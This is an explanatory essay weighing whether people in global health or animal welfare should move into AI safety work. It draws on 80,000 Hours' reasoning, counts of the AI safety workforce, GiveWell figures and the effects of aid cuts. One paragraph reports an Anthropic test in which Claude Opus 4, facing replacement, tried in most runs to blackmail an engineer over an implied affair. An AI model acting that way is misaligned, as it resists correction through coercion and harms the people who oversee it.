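# Should people who work on global health or animal welfare move into AI safety?

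## The choice and the ideas needed to discuss it

People who work on global health or animal welfare could change careers and work on AI safety instead. Whether they should is debated mostly within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. AI safety here means technical, policy and supporting work meant to reduce the risk of very large harm from advanced AI. Global health, animal welfare and AI safety are cause areas, which are broad problems that people choose to work on. Some people in the movement think most of those who can move into AI safety should. Others think many should stay where they are, and still others think a community does best when it spreads its people across causes.

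Three hypothetical people face the choice. One manages a malaria programme. She has spent ten years learning how to get nets and medicine to villages before the rains, and she knows the district health officers by name. A friend has told her that her skills would do more good at an AI safety organisation. Another campaigns for farmed animals, persuading supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He finds the arguments about AI plausible, but he has no technical training and took up the work because he cares about animals. The third is a twenty-year-old student who is good at mathematics and would lose almost nothing by changing direction, because she hasn't committed herself to either cause.

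### What the work consists of

Work in global health aims to prevent death and illness in poor countries, often with cheap measures already tested in trials, such as insecticide-treated bed nets, preventive malaria medicine, vaccines, and vitamin A. A large share of the jobs involve delivering these measures. People buy supplies, train community health workers, visit households to check whether the nets are hanging, and negotiate with ministries. Others run trials, press governments to ban lead in paint, or decide which charities to fund. Much of this work can be measured, at least roughly, by the deaths and illnesses it prevents.

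Effective altruists who work on animal welfare focus mostly on farms, which hold tens of billions of animals. Campaigners press companies to commit to welfare standards, then check that they comply. Investigators film inside farms, lawyers bring cases and draft bills, and scientists develop substitutes for meat. A smaller group studies which animals can suffer and how much. Campaigners can count the hens that leave cages, but people don't agree on how to weigh improving a year of a hen's life against saving a child's life.

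Technical AI safety researchers try to train AI systems to have safe goals, test them for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings, and build monitoring to catch systems that misbehave. For policy work, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which now puts AI first, lists standards and audits, liability law, whistleblower protection, controls on computing power and international agreements. Organisations in both areas also want people for jobs that need no programming, such as running finances, hiring staff, managing research projects, organising training programmes, writing for the public, lobbying legislators and judging grant applications. Of the eight AI career paths that 80,000 Hours lists, only technical research, security and hardware are mainly technical. So the programme manager and the campaigner could apply for work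 in AI safety without first becoming engineers.

### Six terms

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, twice that of a project that is certain to save 50. Much of the case for AI safety relies on a small chance of a very large benefit, and much of the unease about it comes from that reliance.

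*Marginal value* is the good that one more person or dollar does, given what is already there. Clean water is vital, but a second well beside a working one adds little. Marginal value usually falls as a cause grows, with each added person or dollar achieving less than the one before. This is called *diminishing returns*. For example, the first vaccination team in a district goes to the crowded town, and the tenth goes to the scattered farms, where it reaches fewer people. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the usual reason, that people generally take the most valuable options first.

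*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would happen otherwise. If the malaria manager prevents 50 deaths a year and her successor would prevent 40, her staying prevents 10 more deaths a year. The same subtraction applies to the AI safety job, where a runner-up would have done some of the work. A full account also includes what the successor and the runner-up would do if they did not get the posts. 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants ask hiring managers about this directly.

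*Personal fit* is how well a person would do in a given job compared with a typical person in it, and how long they could keep it up. Suppose the animal campaigner wins twice as many company pledges as a typical campaigner, but would do half as much AI research as a typical researcher. If a typical campaigner produces 10 units of good a year and a typical researcher produces 30, he would produce 20 as a campaigner and 15 as a researcher. 80,000 Hours uses the same rule of thumb, that what someone achieves is roughly the value of the role at the margin multiplied by their fit with it.

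A person has a *comparative advantage* in a role if they give up less by taking it than others would. People often mistake this for the thing they are best at. 80,000 Hours illustrates the idea with Carlie and Dave, who can each do research or outreach.

| | Units of good in research | Units of good in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is room for everyone, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, and comparative advantage is irrelevant. Now suppose that each role has room for only one person, so a second person would add nothing. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produce 8 units together, while the reverse produces 6. Dave should do research, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach than at research, because he gives up only 3 units by doing research instead of outreach, while she would give up 5.

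The result depends on Carlie and Dave each responding to what the other does. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should take the research job for 2 units. People rarely know what hundreds of others could do or are about to do, so 80,000 Hours advises them to start from the role in which they would achieve most alone and adjust only where they have good evidence about others. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that situations like Carlie and Dave's are fairly rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. That seems right for a person choosing alone, but the idea is more useful to a small team, or to a hiring manager who can see several candidates at once.

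### Comparing causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability

Nobody can observe the marginal value of a worker in a whole cause area, so effective altruists estimate it from three factors. Scale is the size of the problem, which 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* measures by how many people it affects, how severely and for how long. Neglectedness is how few people and resources the problem already has. Tractability, or solvability, is how readily the problem yields to effort. 80,000 Hours once scored tractability by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* records the switch to a number, the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Doubling the resources might remove between 10% and 100% of the damage from an easy problem, and perhaps 1% from one where progress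 is slow.

With that definition the three parts multiply together. In an invented example, an obscure parasite and a well-known cancer each do a million units of harm a year. Some 2,000 people work on the parasite, and progress is so slow that doubling their number would remove only 1% of the harm, or 10,000 units. Divided among the 2,000 newcomers, that is 5 units each. The cancer has 100,000 people working on it, and doubling their number would remove 20% of the harm, or 200,000 units, which is 2 units per newcomer. One more person does more good on the parasite because so few people already work on it, even though the cancer is twenty times as tractable.

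Because the test multiplies its three parts, it can reveal very large differences between causes, but it also multiplies any errors. In 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours scored ten areas and concluded that risks from AI were over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. Someone who overrates a cause tenfold on each part will find a thousandfold advantage where none exists. For AI, two of the parts, the scale of the danger and the effect of a doubling, are matters of judgement that nobody has measured. People can at least try to count the third, neglectedness.

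### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count of AI safety staff is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). Its revised version lists 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones, about 1,100 in all. The same author's count for 2022 was 400. The fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. If growth has continued at those rates, the same method would give nearly 1,500 people by December 2026.

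The estimates are, by the author's own account, intuitive guesses made after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years were higher than in the previous edition, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers today might be 50 to 100% higher than the estimate of about 600, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that part of the increase came from a change of method, since the new edition credits each organisation with its current size in every year since its founding. That weakens the inference, but the estimate could still be too low because it is based on a list of organisations, and plenty of relevant researchers work in university departments or company teams that do not call themselves AI safety.

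A newer count, which covers only companies, supports the same conclusion. It appeared in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, which Mint ran in India as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 analysis had attributed 105 people to the first three companies combined and had not listed xAI. Growth over the six months between the counts explains little of the difference. Glass.ai's broader definition explains more of it, because it included people who protect users' mental health and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward, many of whom do not work on very large harms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the figure was too low, but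 none would provide a better one.

People who know the field well give higher totals. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He also mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned but not yet published. The low thousands is therefore a better working figure than 1,100, which is closer to a minimum.

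The AI safety workforce is tiny by the standards of other causes. 80,000 Hours compares it with the World Health Organization, which employs over 8,000 people and is only one employer in global health. The difference between 1,100 and 3,000 still matters, because the calculation above divides by the size of the workforce. Using 1,100 when the true figure is 3,000 would overstate the value of one more person almost threefold.

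### Three questions that people run together

The test of scale, neglectedness and tractability is used only to judge which cause would gain most from one more typical person. 80,000 Hours is making this judgment when it calls the challenges from advanced AI the most pressing problems facing humanity. A critic who wants to dispute it has to argue about the size of the risk, how crowded the field is or the prospects of progress. Showing that a particular person would make a poor AI researcher doesn't refute it, because the judgment is about a typical person.

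Whether a particular person should move depends on how much good they would do in each job, which may differ from what a typical worker would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore adds personal fit to the other three factors. The animal campaigner can accept that a typical AI safety researcher does three times as much good as a typical campaigner and still be right to stay, because he would produce 15 units of good as a researcher and 20 as a campaigner. If the job on offer were campaigning for AI legislation, with the same typical value of 30, and he were average at it, he would produce 30 units and should move. The malaria manager has to consider who would succeed her, how much of her ten years of knowledge would lose its use, and her chance of getting an AI safety job. The student has no successor to consider and little idea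 yet of what she is good at, so the ranking of causes should matter more to her decision than to the other two.

An adviser with thousands of readers cannot know how well each would do, and the readers who take the advice all move at about the same time. In the parasite example, the first newcomer adds 5 units. If every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of harm, then once 3,000 people have joined the original 2,000, the next one adds only 2, the same as they would have added by working on the cancer. The advice to move would have been right for any one reader alone, but it is wrong for those who come after the first 3,000. A popular adviser could plausibly cause a change of that size in a field of a few thousand people. A community also has to consider that its favourite assumptions may be mistaken, a risk that a single person with a single career can do little about. Some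 of its members would therefore spread people across causes, which they call worldview diversification. For these reasons, an adviser may do better to explain who should consider moving, and what would count against it, than to tell everyone to move.

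## The case for moving into AI safety

Many of the people who make the case for AI safety began in global health. Benjamin Todd helped found 80,000 Hours because of data showing that the best health treatments do many times more good per dollar than typical ones, and many of its staff began giving at least a tenth of their incomes to health charities. They then looked for even larger and more neglected problems. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, from Todd's 2026 book *80,000 Hours*, describes how the search led them to factory farming, then to threats to future generations, and by 2016 to AI. Todd sees moving from malaria to AI as an extension of the reasoning that leads a donor to choose malaria over a local charity.

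### Five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The stakes are very large, because advanced AI could kill everyone or take the future permanently out of human hands.
2. The time to act is short, because transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within about five years.
3. Few people work on the danger.
4. One more person can help to reduce it.
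5. The work needs many kinds of skill, so most people could find a useful role.

If all five hold, most people who can move should. Todd wrote 80,000 Hours' March 2025 primer on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In the primer, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, he writes that for anyone able to help, "in expectation it's probably the most impactful thing you can do".

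Part of the argument that the stakes are large depends on people who do not exist yet. Todd supposes, for simplicity, that there will be one generation a century for 100 million years, which makes a million future generations. A disaster that ended civilisation would prevent all of them from living, so even a small cut in its probability would be worth a great deal. The same disaster would also kill people alive today, including the children whom bed nets now protect, so there is reason to worry about it even without counting future generations.

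Todd worries most that people will lose control of AI. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than by writing in goals directly, so they can't be sure what goals a system has learned. Companies now train systems to pursue long-term goals, and a system can reach almost any such goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails saying that a new model would soon replace it and implying that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In most runs, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic had contrived the situation, and researchers still dispute why the model acted as it did.

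The argument for a short deadline depends on what happens once AI can do AI research. Todd supposes that the world's chips could then run the equivalent of 10 million AI workers, whereas fewer than 10,000 people now do research on the most advanced systems. Each year, better algorithms have tripled the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run. If the new workers fit three years of progress into one, that number would triple three times, and the same chips would run 270 million. Chip production has also been doubling each year, which would take the total to 540 million a year later. Todd reports that experts give the general argument a 40 to 60% chance of being broadly correct, which he thinks is high enough to act on.

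On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* reports that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned and under control, and only tens work on many of the other risks.

There is less evidence that one more person would help. In a May 2026 interview on 80,000 Hours' podcast, Todd said that METR, a nonprofit that measures how close AI is to doing AI research, had about 30 projects it wanted to do but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. So at least one organisation has useful work for more people, but it is harder to establish that this work makes a disaster less likely. Todd concedes in the primer that people find it extremely hard to know whether their work on AI makes things better or worse.

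Many organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed named operations staff among their biggest shortages, and Todd also sees a need for lawyers, economists and even historians. One of his examples is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy, went into evidence-based policy, then moved to AI ethics and came to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She did not start out with a passion for AI, but Todd thinks people often become interested in the work once they get good at it.

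The short deadline is the most important of the five premises. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, when the stakes were just as large and the field was far smaller, yet it kept promoting a range of causes for another nine years. Todd thought in 2016 that he would do more good by building effective altruism, whose members could change cause later if the evidence changed. In both cases, shorter timelines (earlier estimates of when transformative AI will arrive) strengthened the case for working on AI directly. Without a short deadline, the malaria manager could keep saving lives for a decade and then reconsider. The weakest premise is that one more person helps, and critics who doubt that safety work has achieved much challenge it directly.

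### 80,000 Hours changes its focus

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It now thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also lacked the staff to cover AI well alongside other causes. It would keep its articles on those causes online but do little or no new research into careers outside AI, and it acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected. By its own method of comparing causes, greater neglect slightly raises the value of the next person who goes into health or animal work.

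The staff described the decision as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. They also wrote that they "still don't think that everyone trying to maximise the impact of their career" should work on AI. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* lists exceptions, including people who cannot make a large change now and people who would be far better at a job in another cause.

Supporters of other causes objected. A commenter called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a separate name and keep the original service, which had been refined and had built public trust over thirteen years. Rocky argued that smaller groups could not replace it soon, so promising people would struggle to enter other causes. Rocky added that even if catastrophe were near, somebody should still be reducing human and animal suffering in the time left. 80,000 Hours replied that it might yet create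 a separate site, but had to decide how to use its existing staff and website. It agreed that work on existing suffering was incredibly valuable, and claimed only that its own next efforts would do the most good on AI.

Another critic thought the announcement would hurt committed people in global health and animal welfare who doubted the record of AI safety or expected AGI much later. The critic also suspected that 80,000 Hours would bring more people into AI by helping newcomers weigh several causes for themselves. The chief executive apologised for the hurt, but answered that 80,000 Hours exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit for effective altruism.

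Most of these objections concern what a large adviser like 80,000 Hours owes the community around it. They have some force, because the other careers services were much smaller. But they are less relevant to the malaria manager's own decision, since she could still do more good by moving even if 80,000 Hours should have stayed broad.

80,000 Hours went further in July 2026. The manager of its job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would still list entry-level and junior jobs in those fields, and it planned no change to its listings in biosecurity, nuclear security or building effective altruism. The manager wrote that AI had advanced faster in 2026 than expected, that a long plateau now seemed very unlikely, and that the situation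 was becoming "all-hands-on-deck". If transformative AI is imminent, the manager argued, making it go well matters more for human health and for animals than anything else people can do. This version of the case should interest the malaria manager and the animal campaigner most, because it appeals to aims they already have.

The manager accepted that work outside AI remains much more tractable, but judged that AI's urgency and importance outweigh this. The manager answered the objection that people differ in personal fit by saying that fit for a type of job usually doesn't depend on the cause, because every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. That is true of an accountant, but less true of the malaria manager, with her local contacts, or the campaigner, with his concern for animals. The manager also reported that since the 2025 change, about 88% of the board's users had clicked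 only or mostly on AI-related jobs. But those people used the board after 80,000 Hours had turned to AI, so their clicks don't show where people would do the most good.

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed factory farming and global health among its "core problems", but a month later it stopped advertising most jobs in them to experienced people. It kept the junior jobs mainly because they teach skills that people could later use on AI. A malaria charity that advertises one should know that 80,000 Hours hopes the recruit will eventually leave. Still, the job board's manager wrote that "we could be wrong" and linked to three boards with more jobs in other causes, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

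### Moving quickly and going back

In April 2025, Todd published an article titled *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* His primer from the month before recommends that people with some work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. That is between half a week and five weeks of full-time work, so finding out whether to move takes little time.

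In the 2026 interview he described the steps. People take a short course on the main problems and organisations, and choose a broad path, such as operations or policy. They ask staff at places where they would like to work what would best prepare them to get a job there in three months. They then apply widely, including for fellowships that train newcomers, and use any spare time to produce a piece of work they can show employers. He has seen people make dramatic career changes within months, but he admits that many of the jobs are very competitive, and the whole plan depends on the odds of getting one. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill, even in a different cause, or keep their present job and donate to AI safety.

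He also argues that people who move into AI safety can later return to their previous work. AI has been improving because companies spend ever more on computing power and researchers, and he expects them to run into bottlenecks between about 2028 and 2032. So either AGI arrives within roughly five years of 2025 or progress slows considerably, and someone who tries AI safety for five years will probably find out which. If AGI arrives, they will have been working on it when it mattered most. If it doesn't, they can probably go back, having learned about a technology that will still be important.

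But even people who later go back lose something by leaving. At the earlier figure of 10 extra deaths prevented a year, the malaria manager's five years away would mean 50 more deaths, to be weighed against whatever she achieved in AI safety. When she returned, somebody else would have her job and some of the officials she knew would have moved on. The student would give up almost nothing by spending the same five years on AI safety.

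### Three scenarios and career stage

Since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In May 2026, he cited Jack Clark of Anthropic's estimate of a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. In the middle scenario, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing improvements or computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

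Some people conclude that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true. Each helper would count for more in that case because the world would be least prepared, and anyone who guessed wrong could adjust later. Todd sees a problem with this for young people. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He thinks the best date to aim for is somewhat later than the fastest scenario implies, because people become more able to help over time, even though AI becomes less neglected.

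An invented example shows why career stage matters. Suppose the decisive period ends in either three years or seven. The student could do 1 unit of good a year by starting now, or train for three years and then do 5 a year. The malaria manager could do 5 units a year by starting now, or 6 a year after three years of training.

| | Units of good if it ends in 3 years | Units of good if it ends in 7 years |
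|---|---|---|
| Student starts now | 3 | 7 |
| Student trains first | 0 | 20 |
| Manager starts now | 15 | 35 |
| Manager trains first | 0 | 24 |

The manager should start now if she moves at all, whichever deadline is right. The student should train first unless she is more than about 81% sure of the short deadline. That threshold falls to 52% if work is worth four times as much under the short deadline because so few people are ready.

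Todd's rule of thumb is similar. People under 24 should generally concentrate on building skills and people over 30 on using the skills they have, while those in between could do either. He also expects unusually good opportunities to continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI arrives, so he tells people to plan for a period of 4 to 15 years. He therefore thinks that spending a year becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. Over 15 years it is, because the remaining 14 years would produce as much as 18.2 years at the old rate. Over 4 years, the remaining 3 would produce only as much as 3.9, slightly less than working all 4 at the old rate. His advice to move at once therefore applies most strongly to experienced people, who also give up the most by leaving their current field.

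### The 2022 argument that nobody can be neutral about AI

An argument from 2022, now mainly of historical interest, had a stronger conclusion for longtermists, people who think that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. A superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill us because its goals conflict with ours, leave us unharmed despite having different goals, or share our goals and speed up the growth of whatever we value, such as knowledge or happiness. A small early difference in growth becomes enormous over time. The result would probably be extremely good or bad, so no plan for the distant future could be neutral about AI. Nearly all longtermists who put impact first should therefore work on it, even if only as researchers' assistants or writers of realistic fiction about AI.

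One critic replied that somebody well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce the total danger more by working on that than on AI. The argument also assumed that work on AI would keep doing far more good than work on other causes, even as more people joined. That was easier to believe in 2022, when the field was much smaller.

Its main proponent also made a broader, undefended claim that AI would soon transform whatever anyone cared about, and that everyone should therefore work on something related to AI. The job board's manager made much the same argument about health and animals in 2026. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. The weather affects every farmer, for example, but farmers can do very little about it. AI's effect on malaria or hens gives people a reason to work on AI only if they can change how AI develops or how others use it.

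### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, publicly opposed effective altruism's turn towards AI in 2015, but in 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong. He had known the movement mostly through its concern for animals and through people who were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs in order to donate much of their income. At one of its conferences in the summer of 2015, he found most people talking about AI. The main panel included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Matthews feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do a great deal of good for the poorest people and for animals. He said so in Vox, and most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad.

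At the conference, Matthews had talked to Chris Olah, who was working on AI at Google, Amanda Askell, who was doing a PhD in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal. Olah later more or less founded the study of how neural networks work inside, and co-founded Anthropic. Askell became responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Shlegeris helped found Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Matthews thought at the time that they were making bad career choices, but he now thinks those choices turned out better than he could have imagined.

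He thinks his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. He had assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding if AI were such a big deal. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He was also biased against anything that sounded like futurism, because he saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He does not blame himself for failing to share the exact views of the three, who disagreed about the danger then and still do. Two of them had not even begun working on AI safety full-time.

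Matthews is now much more inclined to believe the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago. Two forecasters from those circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, although they underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. Matthews is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, but he no longer dismisses them. He compares the people who make them to Edward Keenan, a historian who could be called crazy but not a fool for thinking that the collectivisation of farms from 1928 changed Russia more than the Bolshevik Revolution did.

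Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety that also supports health and animal work, so he has some stake in the question. But the AI progress he describes is public, and anyone who avoids AI safety because it sounds like science fiction should take his account seriously.

Matthews's account is weaker evidence that people should move. He shows that this community was right about how fast AI would advance, but not that it reduced the risk. A reader who had shared his scepticism made the same distinction in reply. Olah and Askell have certainly influenced AI, but at a company that also builds some of the world's most powerful systems. Matthews also chose three people who became prominent, and doesn't mention anyone who made the same bet and achieved little.

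Moving into AI safety is also a different bet than it was in 2015. People who moved then entered a field with almost nobody in it and had a decade to become its leaders. Someone who moves in December 2026 can be much surer that AI matters, but will join a few thousand others and may have only a few years to become useful.

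## The case for staying in global health or animal welfare

People who think a malaria program manager should stay in her field usually argue first that she can measure her results there. She can find out how many families slept under nets this year, but in AI safety she could work for decades without learning whether she had made a disaster any less likely. They also point to the collapse of American aid since 2025, and they doubt that AI safety work has achieved much. Some would stay in any case, because they care most about people and animals who are suffering now.

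### Results that people can measure and correct

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, has the most confidence in four programmes. The costs below come from its *Our Top Charities* (2025) and are averages for the money it directed to each programme in 2022–2024.

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
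| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

At these prices, it takes about 900 nets to save one life, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. The last column holds estimates, since nobody can identify the children who would have died, but they are based on many good studies. GiveWell rates the evidence "exceptionally strong" for every programme except vitamin A. That programme has the lowest cost per life saved in the table, but its estimate is also the least certain because results vary more between studies.

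Newer figures are similar. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers the year to January 2026, estimates that the $427 million directed to charities should save about 86,000 lives, at just under $5,000 a life. The grants meant mainly to save lives cost less than that per life saved, because the $427 million also paid for programmes with other aims.

The malaria manager can use these figures to estimate the value of staying in her job. If she prevents 10 more deaths a year than her successor would, staying does about as much good as donating $50,000 a year to GiveWell's charities. Her work in AI safety would have to do more good than that to justify the move.

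Measurement also lets people change course. A doctor from New Zealand who works in northern Uganda had watched his neighbours praise large charities' training workshops on camera, then complain in private that they were useless. He later used his master's thesis to compare ways of delivering health care, and concluded that tiny health centres in remote places could probably do more good than larger facilities or his own doctoring. He and his colleagues have since expanded from 4 such centres to 60 and treated 350,000 patients.

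Over the past decade or so, animal campaigners have persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, checks whether the companies fulfill these pledges. By 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier, according to Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. In the United States, about 5% of hens lived outside cages in 2015. By August 2026, nearly half did, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026).

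The 92% figure slightly overstates the campaigns' success because it counts a small bakery the same as a supermarket chain. If nine companies with 10,000 hens each keep their pledges and one with a million hens does not, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but only 8% of the hens are out of cages. The figure also leaves out pledges due in 2025, including some very large ones. Kroger, an American grocery chain, missed its deadline that year, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The Humane League found that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had quietly removed their pledges.

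Companies are further behind on their cage-free pledges in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from November, names ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its pledge in 2025, but none of those in Greater China did. Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it plans to drop the global target. Sodexo has set deadlines as late as 2035 in some countries.

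These failures are bad for hens, but they support the argument that people in this field can correct their mistakes. The companies publish their figures, so campaigners know which have fallen behind and where. In October, more than fifty campaigners gathered in Bangkok to put pressure on the ten companies.

People can count the hens fairly well, but it is harder to say how much of the change the campaigners caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that laws may explain part of it, since the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 and ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. One advocate guessed, after five minutes' thought, that money from effective altruists was more than 85% responsible for the worldwide progress.

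Supporters of AI safety reply that an effect can be large even if nobody can measure it, and the history of health aid supports them. No trial could have shown what the US Agency for International Development (USAID) would achieve when President Kennedy and Congress set it up in the early 1960s, yet a study in *The Lancet* estimates that its programmes prevented 91 million deaths in the first two decades of this century. Measurement is a good reason to trust an estimate, and an estimate made without it can be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anyone noticing. But the lack of measurement doesn't show that unmeasured work does less good than measured work.

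### Health programmes after the aid cuts

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, ended about 83% of USAID's awards and dismantled the agency. Nearly all of its 10,000 staff lost their jobs, along with as many as 280,000 contract workers (Kenny and Collinson, *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, 2026). New commitments from the main global health account fell from $11.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $7.7 billion in 2025. Halfway through the 2026 fiscal year, total U.S. aid spending was 72% of what it had been at the same point two years before. Other rich countries are cutting too. The OECD projects that health aid from all donors could fall by 29 to 46% between 2024 and 2026 (quoted in allAfrica, *A Child's Fifth Birthday Should Not Depend On a Foreign Budget*).

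Malaria and tuberculosis were the only areas in which USAID's commitments rose in 2025, but higher commitments did not guarantee that medicine was delivered. The State Department took over the remaining programmes with about 700 of USAID's former staff. Each of its contracting officers had to manage about $260 million in awards, four times the load at USAID in 2022, and payments ran late. In northern Cameroon, malaria deaths rose sharply after the supply of medicine broke down, according to the Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank.

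Nobody knows how many people have died because of the cuts to American aid, and the Center for Global Development calls all estimates of the number guesswork. The think tank estimates that American health aid saves one life for every $3,457. At that rate, the fall in health spending of about $3.1 billion between 2024 and 2025 would mean roughly 900,000 lives lost. Compared with 2023, when spending was lower, the fall is only $0.8 billion, which gives about 255,000. Including humanitarian aid, the range is about 500,000 to a million. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the cuts fell on programmes of average effectiveness and that nobody else replaced the money.

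Projections over several years are larger. i-Base's *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* reports a model that projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid continues its earlier decline, and 22.6 million if the severe cuts persist. There is also direct evidence, though it can't provide a total. Gelineau (2026), in *What to Know About USAID and the Deadly Impacts*, lists deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia that the Associated Press has linked to the cuts. The US government insists that nobody has died because of the cuts.

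Many of the people who collected data on deaths also lost their jobs in the cuts, so health work has become harder to measure just as more people need it. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths of children under five would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million. But the article in allAfrica puts the number for 2024 at 4.9 million, which is higher than the projection for 2025, so it is hard to confirm even that deaths rose.

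GiveWell thinks that needs "still far exceed available resources". In December 2025, it expected those needs to keep growing as the effects of foreign aid cuts accumulate (GiveWell 2025). In its *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts*, it also foresees substantial new gaps in malaria prevention. It thinks the best opportunities to help may be still to come.

GiveWell's emergency spending has been small compared with the cuts in American aid. GiveWell had approved about $18 million for urgent needs by April 2025, and over the whole year it made 25 such grants, worth about $53 million. American commitments to global health fell by about seventy times that amount. According to Castanet's *Private donors gave more than $125M to keep foreign aid programs going*, private emergency funds raised a little over $125 million in eight months.

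One of the grants shows why GiveWell moved carefully. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026) describes how GiveWell's researchers considered funding a medical charity in the far north of Cameroon, which had already withdrawn from 10 of 14 health centres in one area. The researchers' figures for child deaths looked implausibly high. Patients were refugees who did not always come back for check-ups, and the conflict made it impossible to send independent researchers to check the figures. A GiveWell staff member eventually found the director of a local hospital, who said it would be a catastrophe if the charity left. GiveWell approved $1.9 million, which was probably a good decision, but it had to rely on much weaker evidence than it has for bed nets.

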